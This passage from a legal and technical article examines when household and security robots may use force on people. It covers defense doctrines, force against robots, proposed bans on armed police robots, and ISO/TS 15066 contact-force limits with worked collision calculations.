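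An owner who is asleep when the robot acts also loses the allowance that courts make for panic. Hörnle observes that the law has defenses for drivers who injure others out of fear and the will to survive, but that these do not fit a programmer who calmly chose the car's response in advance. An owner who picks a robot's settings beforehand is in the same position. The German rule that excuses defenders who use too much force out of fear would therefore be hard to apply when a robot gripped someone too tightly while its owner slept.

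### A right handed to the robot

Another justification for the force is that owners have a right to defend themselves and can delegate it to the robot. People can already delegate some similar powers. Canada's law on defending property covers people who act with the possessor's authority, and clients in Germany can delegate to guards their right to exclude visitors. Delegation also seems to suit the case of the sleeping resident, who has a right not to be attacked even while unaware of the attack.

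But a right can be delegated only to someone or something capable of holding it. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, the law on acting for someone else, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. *Las causales de justificación en supuestos donde interviene la inteligencia artificial (IA)* (Schmieloz, 2025) reports a similar view from Argentina, where a majority at a 2024 national conference of civil lawyers concluded that robots are things and cannot hold rights or obligations. Human helpers do not need a delegated right, because they have their own right to defend other people, including strangers who cannot ask for help.

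If a legislature did allow delegation, it would have to decide whose belief counts. Schmieloz asks whether a machine's defense of the people it serves could be valid, and proposes that courts in civil cases apply the same requirements to the machine as to a person. If the machine did not meet them, the justification would fail, and the owner or keeper would have to pay and could not use the algorithm as an excuse.

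On this test, a court would presumably consider what a person in the robot's place would have believed when the robot used force. That solves the problem of the sleeping owner, but the court would also have to decide whether to imagine that person with human perception or the robot's. A robot may see heat in the dark and yet misread a face that a human would understand.

The test may also be too lenient. People strike early partly because they might not survive waiting. A robot standing between the stranger and the resident can take the first blow, so it can often wait for clearer evidence.

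### The robot as a guard

A security company might instead compare its robot with a human guard. A guard who defends a client relies on their own right and belief, so whether the client was awake has no bearing on whether the guard committed a crime. If the guard makes a mistake, the employer may have to pay the injured person, and the comparison might help someone injured by a robot guard's mistake to recover money.

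The comparison with a human guard fails, however, because a robot has no reasonable belief of its own on which to base a defense. A guard and the guard's employer can each have a defense, but with a robot there are only the company and its staff. The comparison works if a human supervisor watches the scene and approves the force, but then the robot is the supervisor's tool. The supervisor must also make a real judgment, because someone who approves every alert from a dozen robots after a two-second clip can hardly claim a reasonable belief about any of them.

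| Account | Whose belief counts | When it must exist | If the owner is asleep or away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The person directing the robot | When giving the order | Depends on the law on devices, unless an operator is watching |
| Delegated right | Perhaps an imagined person in the robot's place | When the robot acts | Could work, but would need new law |
| Guard | A supervisor's | When approving the force | Works only with a supervisor |

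The tool account fits existing law best. It covers strangers as well as owners, because an owner who sends a robot to help a passerby can claim defense of others. But the owner takes on the same risk that the New York court placed on the helper in *Young*, who did not know he was fighting detectives. If the robot arrives halfway through a struggle, its camera may show even less than a bystander would see.

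### Force against robots

The law is much clearer when a person is defending against a robot. In *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, Froomkin and Colangelo (2015) studied the American rules, including how hard someone may shove an office robot that has rolled over their foot. They had summarized an earlier draft in 2014 in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-defense against overflying drones*. They start from the usual rule that people who reasonably fear harm may take countermeasures in proportion to it. Because a robot is only personal property, people may often take countermeasures against it that would be unreasonable against a human attacker.

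If the robot threatens only property, the damage to the robot generally must not exceed the value of what the defender is saving, though a defender who has to act quickly gets some leeway. As a result, Froomkin said in an interview with GE, the fancier a drone looks, the less right anyone has to damage it. He and Colangelo worry that manufacturers might therefore make their robots look expensive.

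The two scholars are most permissive when a robot invades someone's privacy. They would give people broad freedom to stop a drone that films someone's bedroom, because it will be gone before any court can act and the harm is hard to value in money. They do not extend this freedom to a drone that merely flies over private land, and they think shooting at a drone in a city will rarely be reasonable.

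Ryan Calo, a robotics law scholar at the University of Washington, is more cautious. In Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, he says that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, discourages self-help, and that to justify shooting down a drone, a person would probably need to face a physical threat to themselves, someone else or perhaps their property. The question was still unsettled in 2015, when two courts reached different results. A California small claims court held that a man named McBay had acted unreasonably by having his son shoot down a neighbor's drone, whether or not it was over McBay's land. In Kentucky, a judge dismissed criminal charges against William Merideth for shooting down a drone above his home because she thought it had invaded his privacy.

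German law may allow more force against a robot if the robot can count as an attacker. Hörnle explains that a person who smashes a dangerous robot can rely on necessity, the defense of choosing the lesser evil, if the danger is substantial. That defense is doubtful for someone who shoots down a very expensive drone to stop it taking pictures. Self-defense would be more generous, because the drone's price would not normally matter. But self-defense requires an "unlawful attack", and Hörnle leaves open whether the attacker must be human. The same question arises under the Model Penal Code, which refers to unlawful force by another person.

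Under the usual German definition, an attack must come from human conduct. A robot that someone sends to hurt a neighbor would therefore count as an attack, but a malfunctioning robot would not. Section 228 of the German Civil Code, which covers dangerous things, still lets a person facing the malfunctioning robot destroy it if this is necessary and the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. Argentine law, by contrast, allows self-defense against things and animals as well as people, and so against robots, according to Schmieloz.

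### Afraid of a harmless robot

Zhu and colleagues argue that a person may lawfully destroy a robot if they reasonably believe it is about to cause physical harm, even if it was never going to hurt anyone. Because the robot is property, even a minor threat can make destroying it a proportionate response.

They give three examples. In the first, a robot quietly follows a tired person walking home at night, keeping what its software treats as a polite distance, then speeds up to pass. In the second, a person at a bus stop is trying to read the bus numbers, but a robot keeps moving into the center of their view so that they can see it clearly. In the third, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down. Its designers meant the posture to be harmless, but the person finds it alarming.

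People can usually read such signals from each other. In *Rowe v. United States* (1896), a man who had kicked another man regained his right to self-defense by stepping back, because anyone would understand that he was withdrawing from the fight. No robot movement has a settled meaning like that. Making robots copy human manners may not help either. In an experiment the three researchers cite, people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but trusted a person more when that person approached slowly. The researchers conclude that force against robots should be easier to justify than force against people.

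This is an argument about what courts should do, and it is more convincing for some examples than others. The robot that follows someone in the dark could well frighten a reasonable person into lashing out. The robot at the bus stop is annoying and perhaps creepy, but its staring doesn't threaten imminent harm, and the person could step aside. Fear of harmless robots will also become less reasonable as people get used to them.

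They make four recommendations:

1. Companies and research organizations should state publicly that in a physical conflict a person's well-being always matters more than the robot's, even if the person destroys the robot.
2. Researchers should look for robot behaviors that people react to consistently, and try to turn them into shared norms.
3. Researchers should study how attitudes to robots differ between groups, especially those that new technologies have harmed before, such as Black communities under robot patrols.
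4. Standards bodies should set out how robots should behave around bystanders who neither use them nor understand them.

They favor standards that make robots legible, meaning that a person can tell from watching a robot what it is about to do. A car's turn signal, for example, shows that the driver is about to turn without explaining why. Robots might use agreed light colors and make their approach noticeable.

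Froomkin and Colangelo propose to reduce the same uncertainty through warning markings that show what a robot can do, a registered identification number, penalties for owners who falsely declare a robot harmless, and a total ban on armed robots in the United States. They argue that if no robot may carry a weapon, people have less reason to fear any of them. The same reasoning applies to guard robots with strong hands. If some household robots may lawfully seize people, a guest who sees one reach out has better grounds for hitting it, even if it is only reaching to take a coat.

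### When the robot must give way

Defensive force is lawful only against an unlawful attack, so an owner may not have a robot fight back against a bystander who has a legal right to smash it.

A person who is reasonably mistaken for an attacker can usually defend themselves, because otherwise they would be hurt despite having done nothing wrong. When someone makes the same mistake about a robot, its owner stands to lose only money. German law treats the mistaken person's attack as unlawful, so in theory the owner could still protect the robot, but the limits on self-defense call for restraint toward people who are blamelessly mistaken. In practice, a robot should not use force on a frightened person to save itself. It should stop, back away if it can do so safely, and release anyone it is holding.

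The answer changes if the robot is protecting someone. Suppose the stranger is about to hit the resident, who has told the robot to block the hallway. The stranger has no right to break through, and the robot may stay in place while he kicks it. But if he has dropped the laptop and is trying to leave, it is unlawful for the robot to keep holding his wrist without grounds for an arrest. He may then use reasonable force to free himself, even if he breaks the robot's arm, and the owner cannot lawfully order the robot to tighten its grip.

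## Should robots be barred from using force on people?

A robot has no right of defense of its own, but existing law would sometimes let its owner order it to block or grip an attacker, and legislatures could forbid this. In the United States, the debate about such bans began in July 2016, when Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives on a remote-controlled robot. Joh's *Policing Police Robots* (2016) calls this the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force. Most proposals since have concerned police and weapons. Household robots are privately owned and unarmed, so the arguments need some adjustment to apply to a robot that grips a burglar's wrist.

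### Robots as defenders

In *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (2023), Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues argue for letting robots use some force. They have in mind robots that mainly do other work, such as cleaning or driving, and might defend someone once or twice in their working lives. Their argument starts from the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese, who was stabbed in a crowded residential area. The attack lasted half an hour, and neighbors missed, misread or ignored her cries. Attackers choose the moment and tend to pick someone weaker. The police may be minutes away, and a bystander who steps in risks injury or arrest. A cleaning robot might already be in the building at 3 a.m., feels no fear and can be repaired.

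They would permit a robot to use force on three conditions:

1. An attack is under way or imminent, and nothing short of force can deal with it.
2. Stepping in is likely to cause less harm than standing by.
3. The robot has enough confidence that it understands what is happening and can stop the attack.

The first condition resembles the legal requirements of imminence and necessity. The second needs more work. Cooney and colleagues think a robot has even more reason to help when five people are attacking one, but if the robot had to injure all five, adding up the injuries might lead it to stand by. Self-defense law avoids this result by giving less weight to harm that attackers bring on themselves, and a robot's calculation would need a similar weighting. The third condition is stricter than the law for people, who may try to stop an attack even if they will probably fail.

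Cooney and colleagues imagine a case in 2044 in which a man with a knife follows a woman home from work. Her self-driving car gets in his way and sounds an alarm, but does no more because her country forbids cars to use force. The building's humanoid robot custodian pushes the man back and holds him. The police then take control of the robot remotely. The researchers doubt that most current robots could do all this. They argue more broadly that a ban on force also harms people whom a robot could have saved.

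### A ban on any force

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) proposed a much stricter rule for police robots. Robots could not carry weapons meant for use on people or use any force on them, "including pushing, nudging, or pressing" (Common Dreams, 2022; ACLU of Florida). Bomb-disposal robots would remain legal.

The ACLU's main worry, described by Stanley (2016) in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, is that officers may use deadly force too often once robots make it easier and less risky for them. An article in Reason (2020) pointed out that robots could also reduce the use of force, because officers who are in no danger have less reason to escalate. Police robots have rarely used force, according to *Regulating Police Robots* (2023), so there is little experience to settle the question.

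An early case of private use supports the ACLU's worry. Cooney and colleagues recount that in 2008 a security robot outside an American bar sprayed water at people loitering there. Loitering threatens nobody, so the justifications for defending people would not have covered the spraying.

One of the usual reasons for force also does not apply to robots. Governing notes that police may use force or frisk people for weapons to protect an officer's safety, whereas a robot does not have to fear for its life. But the resident in the hallway is still at risk of being killed, whether the defender is a robot or a person.

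The strongest argument for a ban is that a robot could use force by mistake. The robot ethicist Peter Asaro, whose work Cooney and colleagues review, advises against building robots that can use violent or deadly force on people. He points out that a stick or a rock can be a weapon, that attackers can disguise weapons, and that people who are deaf, blind or mentally ill need special consideration. A household robot would also have to tell attacks from jokes and play-fighting. Suppose it sees 1,000 harmless scuffles and one real attack over its lifetime. If it mistakes just 1 percent of the scuffles for attacks, it will seize an innocent person about ten times, though it was needed only once. Someone could also fake an attack, or hack the robot, to make it hurt a person.

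Supporters of letting robots defend people can reply that human defenders make mistakes too. Patrick Lin and colleagues, in work on military robots that the same review covers, argue that designers should first aim for a robot that does better than people in some ways, especially in avoiding unlawful acts, rather than one that never makes mistakes. Robots do not panic or tire, so they might eventually meet that standard. But a robot that uses force also has to do better than a robot that doesn't. If an alarm, a call to the police and an unlocked door would save most victims, force would help only the remaining ones, and that benefit must be weighed against the harm done when the robot wrongly grabs someone.

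The ACLU's rule is easier to accept for police robots than for household robots. Police robots usually work near officers who can use force themselves, and the state can use the robots against whole communities. A frail resident alone with an attacker may have no help except the robot. But private owners usually have less training and oversight than police officers.

Some scholars take a middle position. The American law professor Ric Simmons expects that the law will let police robots briefly detain suspects and perhaps use non-deadly force under strict management. He would not let them use deadly force or search people's homes, cars or belongings.

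### Private owners and deadly force

According to Cooney and colleagues, Elizabeth Joh argues in her 2017 article "Private Security Robots, Artificial Intelligence, and Deadly Force" that courts should not treat privately owned autonomous security robots like spring guns. She expects that the robots, like spring guns, will injure and kill people, but will have some ability to distinguish a deadly threat from an innocent mistake or a petty crime.

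A robot's having some discretion only partly answers the objection in *Ceballos* that devices lack it, because some may not be enough when the robot's mistakes are fatal. A legislature could accept that a robot differs from a spring gun and still forbid robots to use deadly force, as the Model Penal Code does for devices that protect property.

The legal scholar Dan Terzian goes further than Joh, arguing that robotic weapons can be "arms" under the Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which would give people a right to be defended by robots. If courts agreed, they might strike down the total ban on armed robots that Froomkin and Colangelo want. However, the US Supreme Court has described the protected weapons as "bearable arms", and a 400-pound patrol robot is too heavy for a person to carry. The argument would also barely apply to an unarmed household robot, unless courts treated its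 hands as weapons.

### What people in Japan and the United States accept

Cooney and colleagues also surveyed the public, recruiting 304 people in Japan through an agency and 307 in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After removing people who had left answers blank or given the same answer to every question, they had 299 Japanese and 249 American responses.

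Each participant watched eight animated videos, each eight seconds long, in random order. In every video, someone attacked a human victim and a defender stepped in. Participants rated their agreement that they could accept the defender's actions, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Attacker | Defender | Defender's response | Where acceptance was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, non-lethal force | Human | Push | United States |
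| Human, non-lethal force | Humanoid robot | Push | United States |
| Human, non-lethal force | Self-driving car | Push | United States |
| Humanoid robot, non-lethal force | Human | Push | No significant difference |
| Humanoid robot, non-lethal force | Humanoid robot | Push | No significant difference |
| Human, lethal force | Humanoid robot | Firearm | United States |
| Human, lethal force | Humanoid robot | Push | Japan |
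| Human, lethal force | Humanoid robot | Disarming | Japan |

People were most willing to accept a robot that pushed or disarmed an attacker using lethal force, and least willing to accept the car and the robot that fired a gun. Even so, only the Japanese rating of the car averaged below the neutral midpoint.

The countries did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.056, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05), but they differed on particular defenses. Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a robot doing the same thing, while Americans showed no significant preference. Japanese participants also accepted a push more readily when the attacker was a robot. Americans accepted the robot's use of a gun more than the Japanese did, although they too preferred the robot to push or disarm the lethal attacker.

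These results suggest that many people would not object in principle to a robot pushing an attacker away. They don't show that people object specifically to robots using guns, because no video showed a human defender with a gun. The low ratings for the car are also hard to interpret, since people know that cars can kill.

The samples also have limits. More than two-thirds of the Americans recruited were men, compared with just under half of the Japanese, and men tend to be more favorable to firearms and force. The researchers did not know which states the Americans came from. They discarded about 19 percent of the American responses but less than 2 percent of the Japanese ones, which suggests that many Americans answered carelessly. Discarding identical ratings may also have removed a few people who sincerely accepted or rejected every defense.

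The most serious limit for policy is that the animations made it obvious who the attacker was, and nobody saw a robot seize the wrong person. Support might shrink if people had to accept robots grabbing the wrong person ten times for every rescue.

In another American study, Gallimore and colleagues showed participants a large sentry robot that used a strobe light to guard a checkpoint. The participants preferred it in a military setting rather than a public one. Women were more willing than men to have such a robot at a hospital or on a college campus.

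### Bans and bills

San Francisco has the best-known ban. In late 2022, its governing board approved a policy that would have let police use robots to kill in extreme cases (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). About a week later, after protests, the board reversed itself and banned police robots from using deadly force. The Robot Report described the ban as temporary. The ban does not apply to private owners or to force that is unlikely to kill.

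New York City council members proposed a broader bill in 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended it as a model because it covered both armed robots and any police use of a robot that was substantially likely to cause death or serious injury, such as using an unarmed robot to push someone down a staircase.

In 2024, both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed AB 2681, a bill to ban making, selling or operating armed robots, with no exception for police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Police Magazine (2024), he argued that police sometimes need remotely operated robots to use less-lethal force, for instance to drive armed suspects out of a barricaded building. This is a reasonable argument for exempting police, but it doesn't justify letting private owners arm robots.

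New York State legislators have considered restrictions on both civilians and police. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a bill that exempted the police and the military, and mentions a Montana proposal that also covered local police. Legilist's *S 3049* (2025) describes another New York bill, which would forbid police to use armed robots, unarmed robots that might injure people, and robots for surveillance. That bill was in a Senate committee in January 2026.

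Massachusetts has the most important bill for household and security robots because it covers private owners and some unarmed force. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would make it a crime to knowingly make, sell, possess or operate a robot that carries a weapon. Weapons include guns, chemical irritants and projectiles. A first offender would serve at least 18 months. The ban covers robots that follow remote commands as well as those that respond to sensors. The bill would also forbid using any robot, armed or not, to physically restrain a person. People harmed by a violation could sue.

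The bill's exceptions cover the US and state military, some defense contractors, and robots for which the attorney general grants a waiver for education, entertainment or work on preventing misuse. Police may use armed robots only to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when someone faces imminent death or serious injury, and for related training and testing; the bill does not authorize them to use the weapon on a person. Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) described the police exception more broadly, reporting that police could still use armed robots against imminent threats.

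Boston Dynamics, the Massachusetts maker of the robot dog Spot, supported the Senate version at a hearing in July 2025, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). The Massachusetts House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on May 20, 2026, and the Senate sent it to a committee the next day. That was still the last action listed in LegiScan's *Relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) at the end of August, a month after formal sessions were scheduled to end.

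The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants broader rules for the police. On November 30, EFF's Guariglia (2026) warned in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans have no laws to protect them from police using armed drones and robots. In June, EFF had called San Francisco's ban too narrow. It wants laws to cover both drones and ground robots, prohibit less-lethal harm such as pepper spray and physical strikes, and stop cities and states from buying armed machines.

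EFF also objects to the drones that Campus Guardian Angel planned to test in schools in Georgia and Florida in fall 2026. The company's demonstrations mostly show drones crashing into stationary mannequins. A real attacker might shoot at a drone and hit someone fleeing behind it. Supporters could reply that the attacker is already shooting at people, so a drone that distracts the attacker might still save lives. That is possible, but the company would need more realistic tests to show it.

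### What makers promise

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. 1X, Figure AI and Knightscope were not among the signatories. The pledge concerns weapons, so it would not prevent a signatory from selling a robot that grips people.

A maker's promise also has limited influence on what buyers do. In 2022 the Russian military displayed a robot dog with a rocket-propelled grenade on its back, and Cooney and colleagues trace the machine to a Unitree model. Mintz notes that people elsewhere sell robots with flamethrowers.

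Terms of sale can bind buyers more directly than the pledge. When an art collective mounted a paintball gun on a Spot robot in 2021, Boston Dynamics said its terms forbade customers from using its robots to harm or intimidate people or animals. A customer who broke the terms would lose the warranty, repairs and software updates. Unlike the pledge, these terms also covered unarmed robots. Losing updates could be a serious penalty for an owner whose robot depends on them, but someone who bought the robot secondhand may never have agreed to the terms.

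Companies can change such policies whenever they like. In 2026 Adam Bry, the chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, said on a podcast that the company had been wrong to suggest it would prevent the military from arming its drones. EFF concluded that Skydio will not restrict its customers. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond what Bry said, since the question was about the military, but his statement still shows why EFF wants laws instead of company policies.

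| | Status | Private owners | Unarmed force | Remote operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco policy | Adopted in 2022 | No | Only if deadly | Yes |
| Massachusetts bill | Passed by the House in May 2026 | Yes | Restraint only | Yes |
| California AB 2681 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| ACLU principles | Proposal for police robots | No | Yes | Yes |
| Six makers' pledge | Voluntary, 2022 | Through the makers | No | Yes |
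| Boston Dynamics' terms | As described in 2021 | Yes | If it harms or intimidates | Yes |

### A grip on the wrist in Massachusetts

If the Massachusetts bill became law, a Boston resident who told a robot to grip the stranger's wrist could face up to two and a half years in jail. The bill has no exception for self-defense or defense of others. A court might still apply those defenses, as it does to other crimes, but the resident could not be sure of that when giving the order. A spoken warning that the robot will hold the stranger might also be an offense, because the bill forbids using a robot to threaten a crime.

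The same resident might be allowed to have the robot push the stranger over. The bill does not mention pushing or striking by unarmed robots, so the ordinary law of assault and its defenses would apply. This is strange, because a fall can injure someone far more seriously than a soft grip. Blocking the hallway might count as restraint if it left the stranger no way out.

It is also unclear how "knowingly" would apply to a resident who switched on a guard mode and went to sleep. They would know that the robot might restrain someone, but not that it was doing so. The wording could also cover situations that don't involve crime, such as a care robot holding a confused patient back from a staircase.

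The legislature could fix most of these problems without giving robots a general power to detain people. It could exempt a brief hold that protects someone from imminent injury, require the robot to let go once the danger has passed, and apply the same limits to pushes and blows.

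## What do robot safety standards and product rules say about force?

The Massachusetts bill would make it a crime to restrain someone with a robot, even gently. Engineering standards instead limit how hard a robot may touch a person, mostly regardless of the reason. Committees of experts write these standards, and companies mostly follow them by choice, although some laws reward or require compliance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is the main publisher of robot standards.

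### Which robots the standards cover

ISO 13482 is the closest thing to a safety standard for household and security robots. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as machines that fetch things or help people walk. ISO is replacing it with a broader edition for service robots in homes and businesses. In June 2026, ISO listed the new edition as a final draft awaiting approval. The testing company Intertek already calls the new edition "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey published in October, still cites the 2014 edition.

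ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the public draft of the new edition, excludes "military or public force application robots", as does the 2014 edition. "Public force" most naturally means the police and other state forces, so the standard seems to cover a private company's security robot. ISO's robot vocabulary also gives surveillance as an example of work for professional service robots. The draft applies to a robot with several intended uses if any one of them is within its scope, so a manufacturer couldn't take a housekeeping robot outside the standard by also selling it as a guard.

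The draft excludes flying robots, such as the drones that Campus Guardian Angel offers to schools, and robots that travel faster than 20 kilometers per hour. NEO's listed top running speed is 6.2 meters per second, or about 22 kilometers per hour, so NEO might fall outside the standard unless 1X limits its speed.

The most detailed force limits come from standards for factories. ISO 10218 has two parts: ISO's *Robotics* (2025) covers the robots themselves, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers their installation and use. Both exclude law enforcement, the military, service robots that the public can approach, and consumer products. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), a supplement known as ISO/TS 15066, covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It does not apply to non-industrial robots, although ISO says its safety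 principles can be useful elsewhere.

| Standard | Status | Covers | Relevant exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition; revision at final draft in June 2026 | Personal care robots, widened to service robots in the revision | Military and "public force" robots |
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Published in 2025 | Industrial robots | Law enforcement, military, service robots, consumer products |
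| ISO/TS 15066 | Published in 2016, due for revision | Industrial robots working beside people | Non-industrial robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Industrial robots that must balance | Robots outside industrial settings |

Humanoids need additional rules because they can fall over. A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely when someone cuts its power, but a two-legged robot may collapse and pull down anyone whose wrist it is holding. ISO is planning a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. According to its proposal, ISO had no safety standard for industrial robots that balance actively. In January 2026, Europe began a project to adopt the planned standard, according to the German standards body DIN. Because the standard is for industrial robots, it would not cover a humanoid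 in a home.

In North America, manufacturers can also have their products tested to UL 3300, a safety standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. Intertek lists it among the North American requirements that makers of service robots should prepare for.

### How engineers set the limits

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are meant to keep contact below the point where it starts to hurt. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace them mainly to a University of Mainz study of 100 healthy adults. Researchers pressed a small probe slowly against 29 places on the body and recorded when the pressure became painful. Earlier German recommendations drew on published injury data. One of their criteria was the onset of injury, such as swelling or a minor bruise, according to *Medical/biomechanical requirements* from DGUV, Germany's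 statutory accident insurers.

A robot has to stay within both a force limit, which caps the total push on a body part, and a pressure limit, which caps the force on each square centimeter. A small push from a sharp edge can still exceed the pressure limit. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the force limits for twelve body regions. The table gives seven of them, along with the pressure limits in the technical specification. Ten newtons is roughly the weight of one kilogram.

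| Body region | Sustained force (newtons) | Brief force (newtons) | Sustained pressure (newtons per square centimeter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | No separate allowance | 110 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 120–170 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 140 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 300 | 190–220 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 320 | 180–190 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 190–300 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 440 | 220–250 |

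For the first half-second of contact, the force limit is twice the sustained limit, because tissue tolerates a short knock better than a steady push. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies this rule to collisions with robot arms, allowing up to 280 newtons during the first half-second and no more than 140 after that.

The rule is less clear for a quick grab. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a study of how people interpret the specification, notes that sustained contact is defined in two ways. One definition depends only on whether the body part is trapped, while the other also considers how long the force lasts. If a robot closes its hand on a wrist and lets go after a third of a second, the wrist is trapped but the contact is brief. An engineer could defend using either the limit for sustained contact or the limit for brief contact, which is twice as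 high.

These numbers will probably change. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) repeated slow-pressure tests on 40 healthy men and also measured the most pain they could bear. A later trial, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, struck 37 volunteers instead of pressing on them slowly. Its results differed considerably from those of other studies because the contact conditions differed. According to DGUV, German researchers have since measured limits for impacts directly and submitted them for the next revision. Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 carries over the 2016 limits unchanged.

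The choice of volunteers is the more important weakness for household robots. The Mainz study tested healthy adults, but a robot at home may grip a toddler, a grandparent with brittle bones or a 15-year-old burglar. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) warns that industrial safety assumptions may fail in public spaces, where children and older people may not understand the danger or be able to avoid it. The volunteers also kept still, so the study didn't test what happens when a person's wrists twist as they try to pull free, which is how a restrained person is likely to get hurt.

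### Walking into someone

Engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents soft tissue. As they collide, the spring stores energy until both masses move at the same speed, and the force is greatest at that moment. Setting the peak force equal to the limit gives the fastest safe approach:

v = F ÷ √(μk)

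Here F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the two masses: 1/μ = 1/(robot's mass) + 1/(body part's mass). For the chest, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimeter and an effective mass of 40 kilograms.

If NEO were a rigid 30-kilogram object, it could walk into someone's chest at no more than about 0.43 meters per second without exceeding the limit for brief contact. At its normal walking speed of 1.4 meters per second, the peak force would be about 920 newtons, more than three times that limit. NEO's soft covering would reduce the force, but only a test could show by how much. By the same formula, the padding would have to make the contact more than ten times softer to meet the limit at normal walking speed.

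A 400-pound K5 weighs six times as much as NEO, but its speed limit would be only slightly lower, at about 0.31 meters per second. When a robot is much heavier than the person, the force on the chest depends mainly on how easily the impact moves the person. Zanella and colleagues point out that the energy the robot still has after the first impact can throw the person into further motion.

The limit is stricter if the person has a wall behind them, because the body cannot recoil. NEO could approach at only about 0.32 meters per second and then push with at most 140 newtons. Zanella and colleagues criticize ISO/TS 15066 for not modeling this case separately. A robot that confronts an intruder in a hallway is likely to encounter it.

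They also raise the question of how a stationary robot can remain safe if a person runs into it. This matters for blocking because the formula uses the relative speed of the two bodies. A man who ran chest-first into a stationary, rigid NEO at 3 meters per second would feel nearly 2,000 newtons, seven times the limit for brief contact. A speed limit on the robot can't prevent this. The robot could give a warning or step aside, but if it stepped aside, it would no longer be blocking him.

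### Gripping and striking

When a robot holds a person's wrist, the limit on sustained force is 160 newtons. If only half a square centimeter of a hard robot finger touches the forearm, the pressure limit of 180 newtons per square centimeter lowers the allowed force to 90 newtons. Soft, wide fingers reduce the pressure but don't raise the 160-newton limit.

Zanella and colleagues suggest raising the force limit when the contact area is larger. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), the insurers' guidance for factories, instead requires a robot to meet the force and pressure limits separately. DGUV's approach is safer for a padded robot like NEO. Padding spreads the load across the skin, but a strong push can still injure deeper tissue or, as DGUV notes, knock someone over.

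An adult trying to escape can pull with more than 160 newtons, the weight of about 16 kilograms, so a robot that stayed within the limit would have to give way or let go. The table sets no maximum duration, so the robot could hold a child for an hour without exceeding the limit.

Striking is much further outside the limits. If the moving part of NEO's arm has an effective mass of 2 kilograms, the limits would allow its hand to hit a chest at only about 1.3 meters per second, or a face at 0.2. 1X lists a top hand speed of 8 meters per second. The limits are based on the onset of pain, so a blow could far exceed them and still be too soft to cause the severe injuries that 1X's head injury score measures.

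The sustained force limit for the neck is 150 newtons, but the tests behind it measured pain, not breathing or blood flow, and pressure across the throat could be dangerous at a lower force. DGUV's guidance prohibits any contact with the larynx or eyes, which a designer who read only the force table might miss.

### Contact as a hazard

The standards treat contact with a person as a hazard to reduce. The usual method is to design the hazard out, then add safeguards against what remains, and finally tell users about any risk that is still left. The last step does little to protect an intruder, who doesn't receive that information.

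ISO/TS 15066 allows some deliberate contact. Its force-limiting mode covers "intentional or incidental contact", according to *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023). But the person in contact with the robot is an operator, someone working with it in a space designed for both. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that when contact is unintended, the person must not suffer stress beyond the onset of pain.

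The draft of ISO 13482 defines "allowed contact" as any contact the manufacturer permits. The definition does not require the consent of the person being touched. A manufacturer could perhaps declare that gripping an intruder is allowed, but it would still have to reduce the risk of injury to an acceptable level. The draft has clauses on collisions, physical contact during interaction, mental stress and autonomous decisions, but none of its headings concerns restraint, an unwilling person or an intruder.

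By contrast, the standard for electrified fences allows them to hurt trespassers but limits the shock. No equivalent standard exists for robots that use force deliberately.

Two parts of DGUV's guidance would be hard to reconcile with a robot that detains people. First, a trapped person must always have a way to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes. A burglar would use the switch to escape, but removing it would endanger anyone the robot was holding if the house caught fire or the robot crashed. Second, nobody should be able to switch off or change the safety limits in a way that creates a hazard, as a "guard mode" that raised the robot's grip strength at night would. The guidance does not apply to household or service robots, but the reasons for both rules apply at least as strongly in a home.

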